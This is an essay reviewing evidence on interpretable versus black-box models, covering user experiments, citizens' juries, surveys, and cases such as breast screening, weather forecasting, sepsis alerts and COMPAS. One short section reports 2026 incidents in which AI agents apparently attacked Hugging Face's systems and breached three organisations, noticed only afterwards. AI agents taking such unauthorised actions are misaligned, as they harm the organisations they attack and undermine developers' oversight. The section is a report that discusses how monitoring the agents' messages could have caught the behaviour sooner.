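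*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Participants estimated the prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with the help of a linear model. Some saw the model's formula (an open model), and others saw only its predictions (a closed model). The model used either two features or eight, but both versions gave the same predictions for nearly every apartment, so the groups differed mainly in how much of the model they saw.

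The two-feature formula added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. It worked well for ordinary apartments. The researchers also invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the formula's prediction for it was far too high because the two extra bathrooms added $700,000.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then priced twelve more. One group had no model. The others guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing the predictions, so they understood the model better. But on ordinary apartments they followed their model no more closely than people with the closed eight-feature model followed theirs. For the apartment with three bathrooms, people with an open model stayed closer to the inflated prediction than people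 with a closed one, so they were worse at catching the error.

The later experiments varied the set-up:

| Experiment | People | What was new | Catching the error with an open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | | Worse |
| 2 | 750 | Prices a tenth as high | Worse |
| 3 | 1,000 | People gave an estimate before they saw any model | No clear difference |
| 4 | 800 | Some people saw a warning about the odd layout | Worse without the warning, no clear difference with it |

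The third experiment also measured acceptance in a more direct way:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first estimates $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,000,000 and moves to $900,000 has given the prediction a weight of 0.5. People gave about the same weight to predictions from the open two-feature model and the closed eight-feature model.

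Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that people missed the odd layout because the formula overloaded them with information. The fourth experiment fits this idea but doesn't prove it, because a warning would help people who had missed the layout for any reason. Two coefficients are also not much information, so "distracted" may be a better word than "overloaded". In either case, a lender could try simple remedies, such as asking staff for their own judgement first, flagging unusual applications, and showing the formula only on request.

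The participants were lay people who spent a few minutes with one model. A loan officer who had used the same model for a year might know where it fails.

### Explanations that persuade people

In the apartment experiments, people would usually have done better by copying the model. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) found the same pattern in eight earlier studies, including the apartment study. For that study, it reports an average error of $331,000 for people alone, $232,000 for people with the model and $200,000 for the model alone. When a model is that much better than its users, they have few chances to improve on it. Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate.

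The experiment had 1,626 participants, recruited on Mechanical Turk. Some judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, and others answered questions from a law school admission test. The AI, a deep network built on the language model RoBERTa, got 84% of the reviews and 65% of the law school questions right. Participants were split into groups of about 100. One group worked alone, another saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and the rest also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted either the words that a post hoc method called LIME rated as most important or a passage chosen by a person. For the law school questions, a person wrote the explanations because no program could produce reasonable ones.

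On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI alone 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw highlighted words were right 88% of the time. On the other tasks too, people with the AI did better than either alone, but explanations added no significant benefit.

The averages hide two opposite effects. Explanations of the AI's answer tended to make people accept it. Accuracy therefore rose when the AI was right but fell when it was wrong, at least for beer reviews and law school questions. The AI was right about 42 of the 50 reviews in each set and wrong about eight, so

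change in accuracy = 0.84 × change when the AI is right + 0.16 × change when it is wrong

A 1-point gain in accuracy when the AI is right is enough to cancel a loss of more than 5 points when it is wrong. A hospital that looked only at average accuracy could therefore miss a serious drop in how many errors its doctors catch.

Book reviews were an exception. For these, explaining the AI's answer improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people working alone got these reviews right, so the AI's mistakes were probably easy to spot. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants noticed the mistakes and learned to rely on the AI less.

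The researchers also tried explanations that gave reasons for both possible answers when the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but they were no more accurate overall. Someone who doubts the AI still has to find the right answer herself. However, people liked the version with passages chosen by a person. On beer reviews, 70% of those who saw it called the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's confidence. A company that surveyed its staff could easily conclude that such explanations improve decisions.

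### Higher accuracy without better judgement

Explanations can also raise accuracy without helping anyone to catch errors. Suppose people copy the AI's answer in a share r of cases, picked at random, and otherwise rely on themselves. Then

joint accuracy = r × AI's accuracy + (1 − r) × people's accuracy

In an earlier study that Bansal and colleagues list, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. People working alone were right 51.1% of the time, the AI 87.0%, and people working with the AI 74.6%. The formula gives this last result if people copied the AI in about 65% of cases. If explanations led them to copy it in 80% of cases, they would reach 79.8% without getting better at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones.

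*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* found that explained advice helped. But the researchers used only cases in which the advice was correct, so anything that made participants trust the advice would have raised their accuracy.

A systematic review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first without AI, then with its prediction, and finally with a saliency map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the map, but the second increase was not statistically significant. It might also have come from practice, since the map always came last. The review rated only about 16% of its studies as having a low risk of bias. One of these randomly assigned 118 people to three kinds of explanation.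 Counterfactual explanations, which answer Woodward's what-if questions, produced the highest understanding, trust and satisfaction. But the participants were not doctors, and greater trust in a model does not show that people can catch its errors.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They measured differences with Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary. If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 means a difference of 5 points. Their second review, in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), covers only generative AI, which produces text or images.

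| | 2024 review | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 74 papers, mostly on older kinds of AI | 420 papers on generative AI |
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Effect of explanations | No significant difference | Larger gain over people alone |

In both reviews, people with AI help did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. The second comparison in the 2026 review uses only 54 experiments, because most researchers did not test the AI by itself.

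In the 2024 review, when people alone did better than the AI, people and AI together did better than either alone (g = 0.46). When the AI alone did better than people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments, the AI was right 73% of the time on two different tasks. When identifying fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to copy it every time. When classifying pictures of birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, which they could not have achieved by copying it at random. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, expertise may help a doctor catch a model's errors more than an explanation would.

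The newer finding that explanations go with larger gains is harder to interpret. Explanations from current language models could be more useful than highlighted words were, but they could also be more persuasive, and persuasion alone improves results when the AI is better than its users. The finding can't distinguish between these possibilities because it concerns gains over people working without AI. Vaccaro and colleagues call this part of the analysis exploratory because they tested many factors without correcting for the number of tests, and because experiments with explanations may differ from the others in further ways. AI agents also found the papers and extracted the numbers, with only small checks by people.

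Neither possibility has much bearing on interpretable models. The 2026 review excluded simple predictive models and rule-based aids. Bansal and colleagues tested explanations added to black boxes, as did the neurosurgeons' experiment, and such explanations may be unfaithful to the model. Of the experiments here, only those on apartment prices showed people the workings of an interpretable model, but they compared it with a similar model whose workings were hidden, not with a deep network.

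### Two juries and four scenarios

People affected by a decision usually can't overrule the model, but they may have views about which model should make it. van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, report on two citizens' juries that met in Manchester and Coventry in 2019. Each had 18 members of the public, chosen to resemble the population of England, who spent five days hearing experts and discussing the evidence. They then chose between three systems:

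- A, an expert system that was less accurate than human experts but could explain its decisions fully
- B, a random forest that was as accurate as human experts and could say which factors mattered but not how
- C, a deep network that was more accurate than human experts but gave no explanation

The 36 jurors voted on four uses:

| Scenario | A: full explanation | B: partial | C: none |
|---|---|---|---|
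| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching donated kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

The stakes can't fully account for this difference, because they are high in criminal justice too. The jurors' reasons suggest that they wanted explanations when people could act on them. A rejected job applicant can improve her skills and an offender can change his behaviour, whereas a stroke patient mainly needs the right treatment quickly. One group said of the kidneys, "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won". That reasoning is less convincing for a patient who is repeatedly passed over, and some jurors thought an explanation might help patients improve their chances of getting a kidney. Jurors also worried more about biased data in the non-medical cases, and some saw explanations as a way to find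 the bias.

The witnesses may also have influenced the votes. In the health scenarios, jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and from a stroke support worker. In the other two, they heard from recruiters and criminal justice experts, who would use the systems but not be subject to their decisions.

The votes also depended on accuracy levels that the organisers had set to give jurors clear choices. A juror who preferred C for kidneys gave up the explanation for a large, certain gain in accuracy. Pollack and colleagues studied a different kidney decision, but on their data the best black box was only 1.4 percentage points more accurate than a system of readable rules. The jury votes don't show how people would choose when the gap is that small.

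Doctors may have different priorities from the public. In a survey by Diprose and colleagues, which van der Veer and colleagues cite, 88% of 170 physicians preferred explainable AI. But the physicians did not have to choose between explainability and accuracy.

### What people say in surveys

Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, asked about explanations that reduced accuracy and explanations that did not. Their seven studies had 2,475 participants in the United States and Britain.

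In the first, 170 people rated how important it was for an AI to be explainable for 20 uses, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). The median was 5 for reviewing parole, 3 for reporting political news and 2 for organising pictures. Ratings did not differ significantly between AIs that decided by themselves and AIs that only advised a person. Samples chosen to represent the American and British populations gave average ratings of 3.70 and 3.68 across all uses.

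A later study varied the stakes of an AI's allocation decisions and the scarcity of what it allocated, such as vaccines or seats for standby passengers. People cared more about explanations when the stakes were high or supplies were short. People also cared about explanations when the AI was accurate. In a study of systems that were right 60% to 90% of the time, the average rating never fell below 3.72.

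The answers changed when people had to trade accuracy for explanations. In two studies, with 112 and 1,344 people, participants moved a slider between an AI that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" and one that was the reverse. On average they preferred accuracy, and more so when stakes were high or supplies were short, the same conditions in which people had called explanations most important. In the larger study, however, stakes and scarcity made very little difference to the answers.

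The overall preference was not strong either. The reported statistics imply that the average answer was about a quarter of a standard deviation from neutral, so many people probably leaned towards explanation. The slider may also have favoured accuracy, because an AI that is "not at all accurate" is useless however well someone can explain it. Nussberger and colleagues add that their instructions defined accuracy in terms of mistakes, which may have made accuracy seem more important.

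Nobody in the surveys or juries had to bear the consequences of a decision. A person who says she would accept an unexplained refusal might feel differently after a bank has turned her down, and these studies did not test this.

### People who build and check models

One reply to the disappointing experiments is that interpretability mainly helps developers and auditors, who look for faults in a model before anyone relies on it. In the apartment study, for example, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could invent an apartment that would fool their model because they had seen in its formula how much each bathroom added to the price. Their participants saw the same formula and were worse at catching the error. The researchers were trained to spot such a weakness and were looking for one, while the participants were trying to price apartments.

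There seems to be good reason not to judge interpretable models only by how they affect the people who use them. A loan officer has a few minutes for each case, but an auditor can study a formula for a week, and a correction then benefits every later applicant.

The reply still needs evidence, because few of these experiments tested developers or auditors. Bansal and colleagues cite research in which explanations misled data scientists into trusting models too much when deciding whether to deploy them, so technical training may not be enough to prevent this mistake. An auditor who cannot see inside a model can also find faults by testing it on unusual cases, such as an apartment with three bathrooms and one bedroom, although she has to think of them first. Researchers could test the reply directly by planting known faults in a set of models, giving half of the auditors the formulas and the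 other half only the outputs, and counting how many faults each group finds in the same time.

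## What happened when black boxes were put to use

Hospitals, courts and weather services already use black boxes, and some of these systems have had faults that nobody introduced on purpose. Their records can be compared on four points: how people discovered the errors, how soon they knew the outcomes, whether an interpretable alternative existed, and whether reading the model would have helped.

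### Breast screening with one radiologist or two

Two radiologists normally read each breast X-ray in the Swedish screening programme. The MASAI trial tested whether a deep network could take over part of this work. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to the usual double reading or to reading with AI.

The trial used Transpara. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes it as based on a convolutional neural network, a kind of deep network often used for images. The software scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also helped the radiologists spot suspicious areas. A radiologist read every examination, so the trial tested radiologists working with the network, not the network alone.

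Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results. They concentrate on interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between two screenings, or within two years of a woman's last one, after screening has missed them. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, brings these results together with the trial's earlier reports:

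| Result | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists also had 44% less reading to do. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI if it raised the rate of interval cancers by less than 20%. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the AI met that criterion. The trial doesn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

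The first two rows add up to 7.95 known cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 6.76 without. Random assignment should have made cancer about equally common in both groups, so the AI group has about 1.2 more per 1,000 than expected. Some of the difference may be chance. The rest would be cancers that, without AI, would have appeared more than two years later or would never have harmed the woman. Finding a cancer that would never have harmed her is overdiagnosis and leads to unnecessary treatment, but it still raises the sensitivity figure. As Sánchez points out, the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

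The trial's final report appeared more than three years after the last woman joined, and by then there was a newer version of the software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares the trial's version, 1.7, with version 2.1 on Norwegian data. The new version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, against 87.1% for the old one, and did no better on interval cancers. A hospital that installs version 2.1 is using a network that the trial did not test, although these figures give no reason to think it is worse.

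The trial had no interpretable model for comparison. The alternative to the network was a second radiologist, whose judgement nobody can fully inspect either. Inspecting the network probably couldn't have replaced the trial, because the rate of interval cancers depends partly on what radiologists do when they see a low score.

Some deep-learning systems work without a specialist checking each case. Sánchez describes a trial in which one such system screened 900 people with diabetes for eye disease. It detected 87.2% of those with the disease and cleared 90.7% of those without it. Sánchez also describes a possible harm from routine use that inspecting a network would not reveal. In one study of colonoscopy, doctors who had become used to AI found precancerous growths in 22.4% of patients when they worked without it, compared with 28.4% before AI arrived. The study only compared two periods,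 so something other than AI may have caused the drop.

### Weather forecasts checked every day

The networks in Beisbart's weather example made slightly worse forecasts than a leading conventional model, but newer networks often make better ones. In February 2025, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) began issuing forecasts from a deep network, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS). The Centre still runs its physics-based model and checks both models' forecasts against the weather that follows.

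Haiden and Chevallier, in *Forecast performance 2025*, reported that the AIFS network's errors were typically 5% to 15% smaller than those of the physics-based model for forecasts several days ahead. For rain, the improvement amounts to between half a day and a full day of extra warning. AIFS also predicts the paths of tropical cyclones better, but it tends to underestimate their strength, which is a serious fault for anyone deciding on an evacuation. Haiden, in *Medium-range forecast skill of 2m temperature in the IFS and AIFS* (June 2026), reported an advantage of 10% to 15% for temperatures near the ground, though AIFS did worse than the physics-based model in mountainous areas.

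Europe's record heat in 2026 was another test. *Forecasting the European heatwaves of May to July 2026* (Magnusson, 2026) compares forecasts for London Heathrow on 26 May and Angers, France, on 24 June. A few days ahead, AIFS forecast higher temperatures than the physics-based model in both places and was closer to the measured temperatures. Over Germany, however, its forecasts that summer were more often too warm.

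ECMWF is evaluating its own system here, but it publishes the scores, and anyone with a thermometer can check a temperature forecast. The outcomes are known within at most about two weeks, and thousands accumulate every year, which is better feedback than any hospital gets.

Even so, AIFS went into service with a fault. At certain fixed points, including one in the English Fens and one in southern Mongolia, it could forecast rain day after day under clear skies, usually a millimetre or two a day but up to 25. ECMWF's *Known AIFS Single forecasting issues* attributes the fault to an unphysical relationship the network had learned between soil moisture and rain.

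*Adding Land Variables to the AIFS and introduction to Direct Observation Prediction* (Pinnington, 2026) explains how AIFS came to forecast false rain. The network had learned to predict rain partly from wet soil, because rain makes soil wet and the two go together in the training data. The first forecasts were very good. Then ECMWF upgraded the physics-based system that supplies AIFS with its starting conditions, the soil moisture values changed, and blobs of false rain appeared in the forecasts. The blobs disappeared after ECMWF retrained the network with a hundred times less weight on soil moisture. ECMWF put the new version into service on 31 July, about five months after the launch (ECMWF, 2025).

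People noticed this fault without interpreting the network, because the maps looked wrong. But they needed a causal explanation to repair it, and they found one short enough to fit on a slide. The repair supports the explanation but doesn't quite prove it, because retraining changes every weight in a network. If someone had seen the network's link from soil to rain before the launch, a meteorologist might well have objected to it.

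Accuracy scores can miss such problems. In *Implementation of AIFS v2*, Clare, Hahner and colleagues report that the earlier version forecast air rising and sinking too fast at the top of the atmosphere. The second version, introduced in 2026, fixed this, but the fix did not directly improve its scores. They also tested the old version on starting conditions from the latest upgrade of the physics-based system, and its temperature errors rose by up to 20%. Further training on the new conditions removed nearly all of the increase. A record of good forecasts is therefore evidence of how well a network will forecast only while its inputs stay similar. ECMWF knew to check because it controls both systems.

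The physics-based model is the closest thing to an interpretable alternative. Nobody could follow a whole run, but its programmers know which physical laws it contains. This has not made its faults easy to explain. It has long underestimated the highest temperatures in heatwaves, and according to Magnusson, several investigations have found no clear cause. It also had its own problem with soil moisture in 2025, and ECMWF (2025) apologised for not telling users sooner about an emergency fix in May. ECMWF still needs this model because it shows finer detail than AIFS and because AIFS could not start a forecast without it.

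### Asthma and pneumonia

A fault in a medical model can be harder to see, because no map looks wrong. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, a 2015 paper by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, describes the best-known example. A project in the mid-1990s tried to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home.

Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project, with an AUC of 0.86 on one set of patients, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. A less accurate program, whose rules were readable, produced a rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. This was true of the data because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to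 send home would have withheld the care that kept these patients alive.

Nobody had found the asthma rule in the networks, but the researchers inferred that the networks must have learned it too, since they were trained on similar data. The researchers knew ways to correct a network for asthma, for example by retraining it without that feature. They rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else might need correcting. If pregnant women also got extra care, for instance, a network might have learned that pregnancy was safe. The project went ahead with logistic regression, which had also learned that asthma lowered the risk, but which the researchers could correct by changing one number.

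Caruana and colleagues later returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 facts about each. Their readable model added up one curve per fact and ten terms for pairs of facts. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly above a random forest at 0.846 and boosted trees at 0.849. An older neural network had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same data, which would make the network roughly as accurate as the readable model. The 1990s team had given up accuracy to get a model it could check, but might not have needed to with the methods available twenty years later.

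The new model had learned the same thing about asthma, but a doctor could see this on a graph and redraw the line. Other graphs showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients also got earlier or more aggressive care. Finding such a pattern is easier than correcting it, because the records don't show how many patients with asthma would have died if treated at home. Deleting the asthma term may not be enough either, since wheezing is another of the 46 facts and could carry some of the same information.

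This case is a strong argument for readable models because testing on more records would not have exposed the error. The asthma rule makes predictions about those records more accurate, so a model that used it would have scored higher on an accuracy test. The error would have shown up in outcomes only if hospitals had sent patients with asthma home, and some of those patients would have died.

Someone could still have found the rule without reading a network, by switching asthma on and off in a patient's record and watching the predicted risk. Doing this for each of the 46 facts is easy, and there are only 1,035 pairs of facts. But they would still have to recognise that one of the results was medically absurd, just as the reader of a graph does.

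### A sepsis alarm in hundreds of hospitals

No hospital used the pneumonia networks to decide whom to admit, so the networks harmed nobody. But Epic Systems released a model in 2018 to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

In 2021, Wong and colleagues compared the sepsis model's warnings with what happened to patients. According to *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, they found an AUC of 0.63, well below what earlier reports had suggested. The model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its warnings were correct. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs elsewhere from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

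Hospitals often learn within hours or days whether a patient has sepsis, so the outcomes needed to check the model's predictions were available almost from the start. But this validation, which compared the two, came three years after the model's release.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) describes this Epic sepsis model as a form of logistic regression. The model added up points for facts about the patient, and doctors could have followed it if Epic had published the formula. Only that secrecy made it a black box, although people often cite it as a failure of black-box AI.

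Reading the formula would have revealed one weakness, its use of antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who prescribes antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so some of the model's warnings would have given her no new information. But reading the formula could not have shown that the model would work at one hospital and fail at another. Each hospital had to test it on its own patients to find that out.

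The second version of Epic's sepsis model, released in 2022, uses boosted trees and is much harder to follow than the first. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. The second version did better at every site, with an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of complexity, because Epic had also addressed known flaws in the first version and let each site adjust the second to its own past patients.

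Even the better version gives many false alarms. At the University of Michigan, a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases also flagged 17% of the patients without sepsis. About 410 of every 10,000 visits there involved sepsis. The model would catch 246 of these, miss 164, and raise about 1,630 false alarms. The test left out patients who developed sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count yet. They made up between a tenth and a third of all sepsis cases, depending on the site.

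More than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, four years after the validation found that it performed poorly. Some may have tested it and found that it worked for their patients, but Wong, Currey and colleagues note that hospitals commonly install such tools without testing them.

### A wrong answer on a parole form

Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York State, had a nearly perfect record of rehabilitation when the parole board turned him down. An article archived by the AI Incident Database attributes the refusal to a high score from COMPAS. According to *Code of Silence*, he then discovered that the prison employee who completed his assessment had wrongly ticked "yes" for one question.

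Rodríguez could see the wrong answer, but the company that makes COMPAS keeps the weights secret, so he would ordinarily have had no way to tell whether the mistake had changed his score. He had to find a way around the secrecy to show that something had gone badly wrong. *Code of Silence* describes a related problem for a defendant named Loomis, who could not find out whether COMPAS had counted his sex against him.

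A mistake like this is not surprising. If each of a form's 130 entries independently had a 1% chance of being wrong, about 73% of forms would contain at least one mistake. Most mistakes may not matter, but if one in 20 were serious enough to change the decision, about 6% of forms (1 − 0.9995^130) would contain a serious one, affecting around 60 people in every 1,000. Both rates are assumptions, so these figures show how small errors add up, not how often COMPAS goes wrong.

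The board could not have detected the error from outcomes. When it keeps a man in prison, it never learns whether he would have committed a crime outside, so it cannot tell whether his score was too high. A lender has the same problem with applicants it refuses. Rodríguez himself had the best chance of finding the mistake, because he knew the right answers and had a strong reason to check.

Short rule lists predict arrests about as accurately as COMPAS, so an interpretable alternative was possible. With such a list, he could have corrected the answer and worked out the new result by hand. Publishing the COMPAS formula would have helped him almost as much, because the obstacle was secrecy, though neither change would have prevented the employee from ticking the wrong box.

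### AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic

Companies also use general-purpose AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision. As with other uses of language models, no interpretable model can do the same work.

In several incidents in 2026, developers found out late what their agents had done. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed on 16 July that someone had attacked its systems. According to its August technical report, OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, which had ended a week earlier. At the end of July, Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April.

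METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the Hugging Face attack and reported in August 2026 that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Investigators could study these afterwards without interpreting the network's weights. An explanation of the network might have helped OpenAI predict the behaviour, but someone reading the messages as they appeared might have noticed it much sooner.

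### Which failures people hear about

The answers to the four questions differ a good deal from one system to another:

| System | How problems came to light | When outcomes were known | Interpretable alternative | Would reading the model have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast screening network | Randomised trial | Up to two years after screening | None in the trial | Probably little |
| Weather network | Odd-looking maps and routine checks | Within about two weeks | Physics-based model, usually less accurate | Yes, with the false rain |
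| Pneumonia networks | A rule that another program learned | Soon, but treatment distorted them | Yes, about as accurate by 2015 | Yes |
| First Epic sepsis model | Outside researchers | Within days | The model was simple but secret | Partly |
| COMPAS | The prisoner checked his form | Never, while he stayed in prison | Yes, about as accurate | Yes |
| AI agents | The victim, or a later review | Days to months | None | Unclear, but their messages could have |

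Inspecting how the models worked would have been most valuable for pneumonia and parole, where outcome data were misleading or missing, and least valuable for breast screening, where researchers had run a large trial. This pattern is plausible, but it is based on six systems that were not chosen at random.

Failures attract more attention than successes. Journalists don't report on a network that reads X-rays adequately for ten years, and incident databases don't record it. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use a black box and 1,000 use an interpretable model, and 50 systems of each kind fail. If reporters cover 40% of the black-box failures and 20% of the others, the public hears of 20 black-box failures and 10 interpretable-model failures, and could easily conclude that black boxes fail twice as often. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from a list of cases without knowing how many systems are in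 use and how many failures go unreported.

Faults also have to be found before anyone can report them. Researchers found the asthma rule in a readable model and only inferred that the networks contained it. If that is typical, more faults of this kind will be recorded in readable models than in black boxes that have the same faults, because people can see them in readable models. This bias works against readable models, and nobody knows whether it is larger or smaller than the bias from news coverage.

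The cases are also weaker evidence about deep networks than their fame suggests. COMPAS and the first Epic model were secret formulas that people could probably have understood, and the pneumonia networks never reached a trial.

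## When the use of a black box is justified

Lenders and hospitals have to decide whether to use a network before they know how it will fail. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several tests for that decision, and the tests give different answers in two ordinary cases. In the first, a lender uses a network to reject a loan applicant who earns $3,000 a month and pays $1,300 of that toward her debts. The lender also has a points table that predicts defaults about as well. In the second, a hospital's network gives a woman's breast X-ray a low score, a radiologist also thinks it looks clear, and she goes home. The hospital has no interpretable model that reads X-rays as well as the network.

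### A ban and a duty to report

Rudin suggests a legal ban on deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. Companies that sold one anyway would be accountable, and she thinks the sale could count as false advertising. Under this ban, the lender would have to use its points table, but the hospital could keep its network because it has no equally accurate alternative.

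One of her examples comes from the 2018 California wildfires. Google was using air-quality predictions from BreezoMeter, whose secret model rated the air as ideal for outdoor activities while people were finding ash on their cars. The US Environmental Protection Agency already had a free index that she thinks would have been reliable.

The ban depends on what counts as equal performance. Suppose the lender tests both models on 10,000 past loans and they disagree about 500 of them. The network gets 270 of these right and the points table gets 230, so the network is 0.4 percentage points more accurate. But even if the two models were equally good, chance would typically produce a difference of about 22 loans (√500) in either direction. A difference of 40 is therefore not quite enough to rule out a tie, and a regulator would have to decide who bears the burden of proof, which Rudin puts on the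 company.

A tiny but real advantage would also permit the black box. A lender that wanted to keep its network could create such an advantage by putting little effort into the points table.

Her weaker proposal would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The lender could keep its network but would have to publish both accuracy figures, and its customers could ask whether a difference of 0.4 points justified using a black box. The hospital would have to try at least one interpretable method and report the result, even if it was poor. This duty seems easier to defend than the ban, because if a regulator is wrong about which models count as interpretable, the duty produces a misleading report, while a ban could keep a useful system out of a hospital.

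Rudin admits that a ban applied too broadly could discourage companies from working on problems where machine learning would help. She suggests paying the creators of an interpretable model a lump sum, since they could hardly charge for each prediction once everyone could read it. She also accepts black boxes as a research tool, for example to find out what accuracy to aim for in an interpretable model.

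### Decisions that need reasons

Scott Robbins, in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (2019), argues that the need for an explanation depends on the decision and its possible harms, not on the kind of system that makes it. A system that can't give reasons shouldn't make decisions that need them, but its opacity is no objection to using it for other decisions. A loan refusal seems to need reasons. Reading a cancer scan is different, because the patient either has cancer or doesn't, and later examinations can usually show which. A decision to operate would need reasons, but a doctor could give them after a biopsy.

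Robbins argues that there is a further "catch": an explanation is useful only to people who already know which considerations are acceptable, and those people can automate the decision without machine learning. This conclusion doesn't follow, because a lender may know that income, debts and time in a job are acceptable considerations without knowing how many points to give each one. Learning the points from past loans is a sensible use of machine learning. The catch is a bigger problem for networks that find their own considerations.

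Müller gives a reason to accept Robbins's starting point. He traces the worry about opacity to the human practice of justifying actions, in which people expect more justification when the stakes are higher. He thinks the people who use an AI system must be able to explain the decisions they base on it, but he doesn't expect the system to explain its own reasoning. A lender that uses AI to decide on a loan, for example, owes the applicant an explanation.

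The kind of explanation she needs depends on what she wants to do with it. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) discusses the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, who bases a right to explanation on "informed self-advocacy", people's interest in being able to navigate society's rules and stand up for themselves. The paper distinguishes three purposes for an explanation. It can justify using the model at all, show her what to change so that her next application succeeds (recourse), or give her enough information to demand that the lender revoke the decision (contestability).

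An explanation can offer recourse without making a decision contestable. Suppose the lender's model allows repayments of up to 40% of income, or 50% after five years in the same job. The lender has recorded that the applicant has been in her job for two years, but she has been there for six. Her limit should have been $1,500, and she should have got the loan. The lender tells her that she would have qualified if her repayments had been $1,200 or less. This is true of the model and shows her how to qualify next time, but it doesn't mention her job, so she has no reason to check the lender's record of it.

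Huang and Grote conclude that such explanations are an inefficient way to find errors in data. They propose letting people ask the model a limited number of their own what-if questions. If the applicant asked what would have happened with six years in her job, the answer would be "approved", and she would know something was wrong with her record, though showing her the record would be simpler still.

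Both remedies work with a network, because it can be run again without anyone understanding it. But neither shows her that the lender's rule is fair. To show that, the lender has to know roughly what the rule is. If the network has learned to penalise people for where they shop, a manager who doesn't know this can't defend or correct it.

Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that opacity is a defect even when the decisions are correct, because people who can't see the reasons for a decision experience it as arbitrary. Where explaining every output isn't feasible, Abiri accepts substitutes such as published principles about what the system is for, short letters giving reasons for serious decisions, and a predictable way to have a decision reviewed.

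The letters are the weak point of this proposal. If nobody knows why the network refused the loan, a letter giving reasons is a guess or a rationalisation. A second review by a person is more dependable, because the reviewer can decide afresh and give her own reasons.

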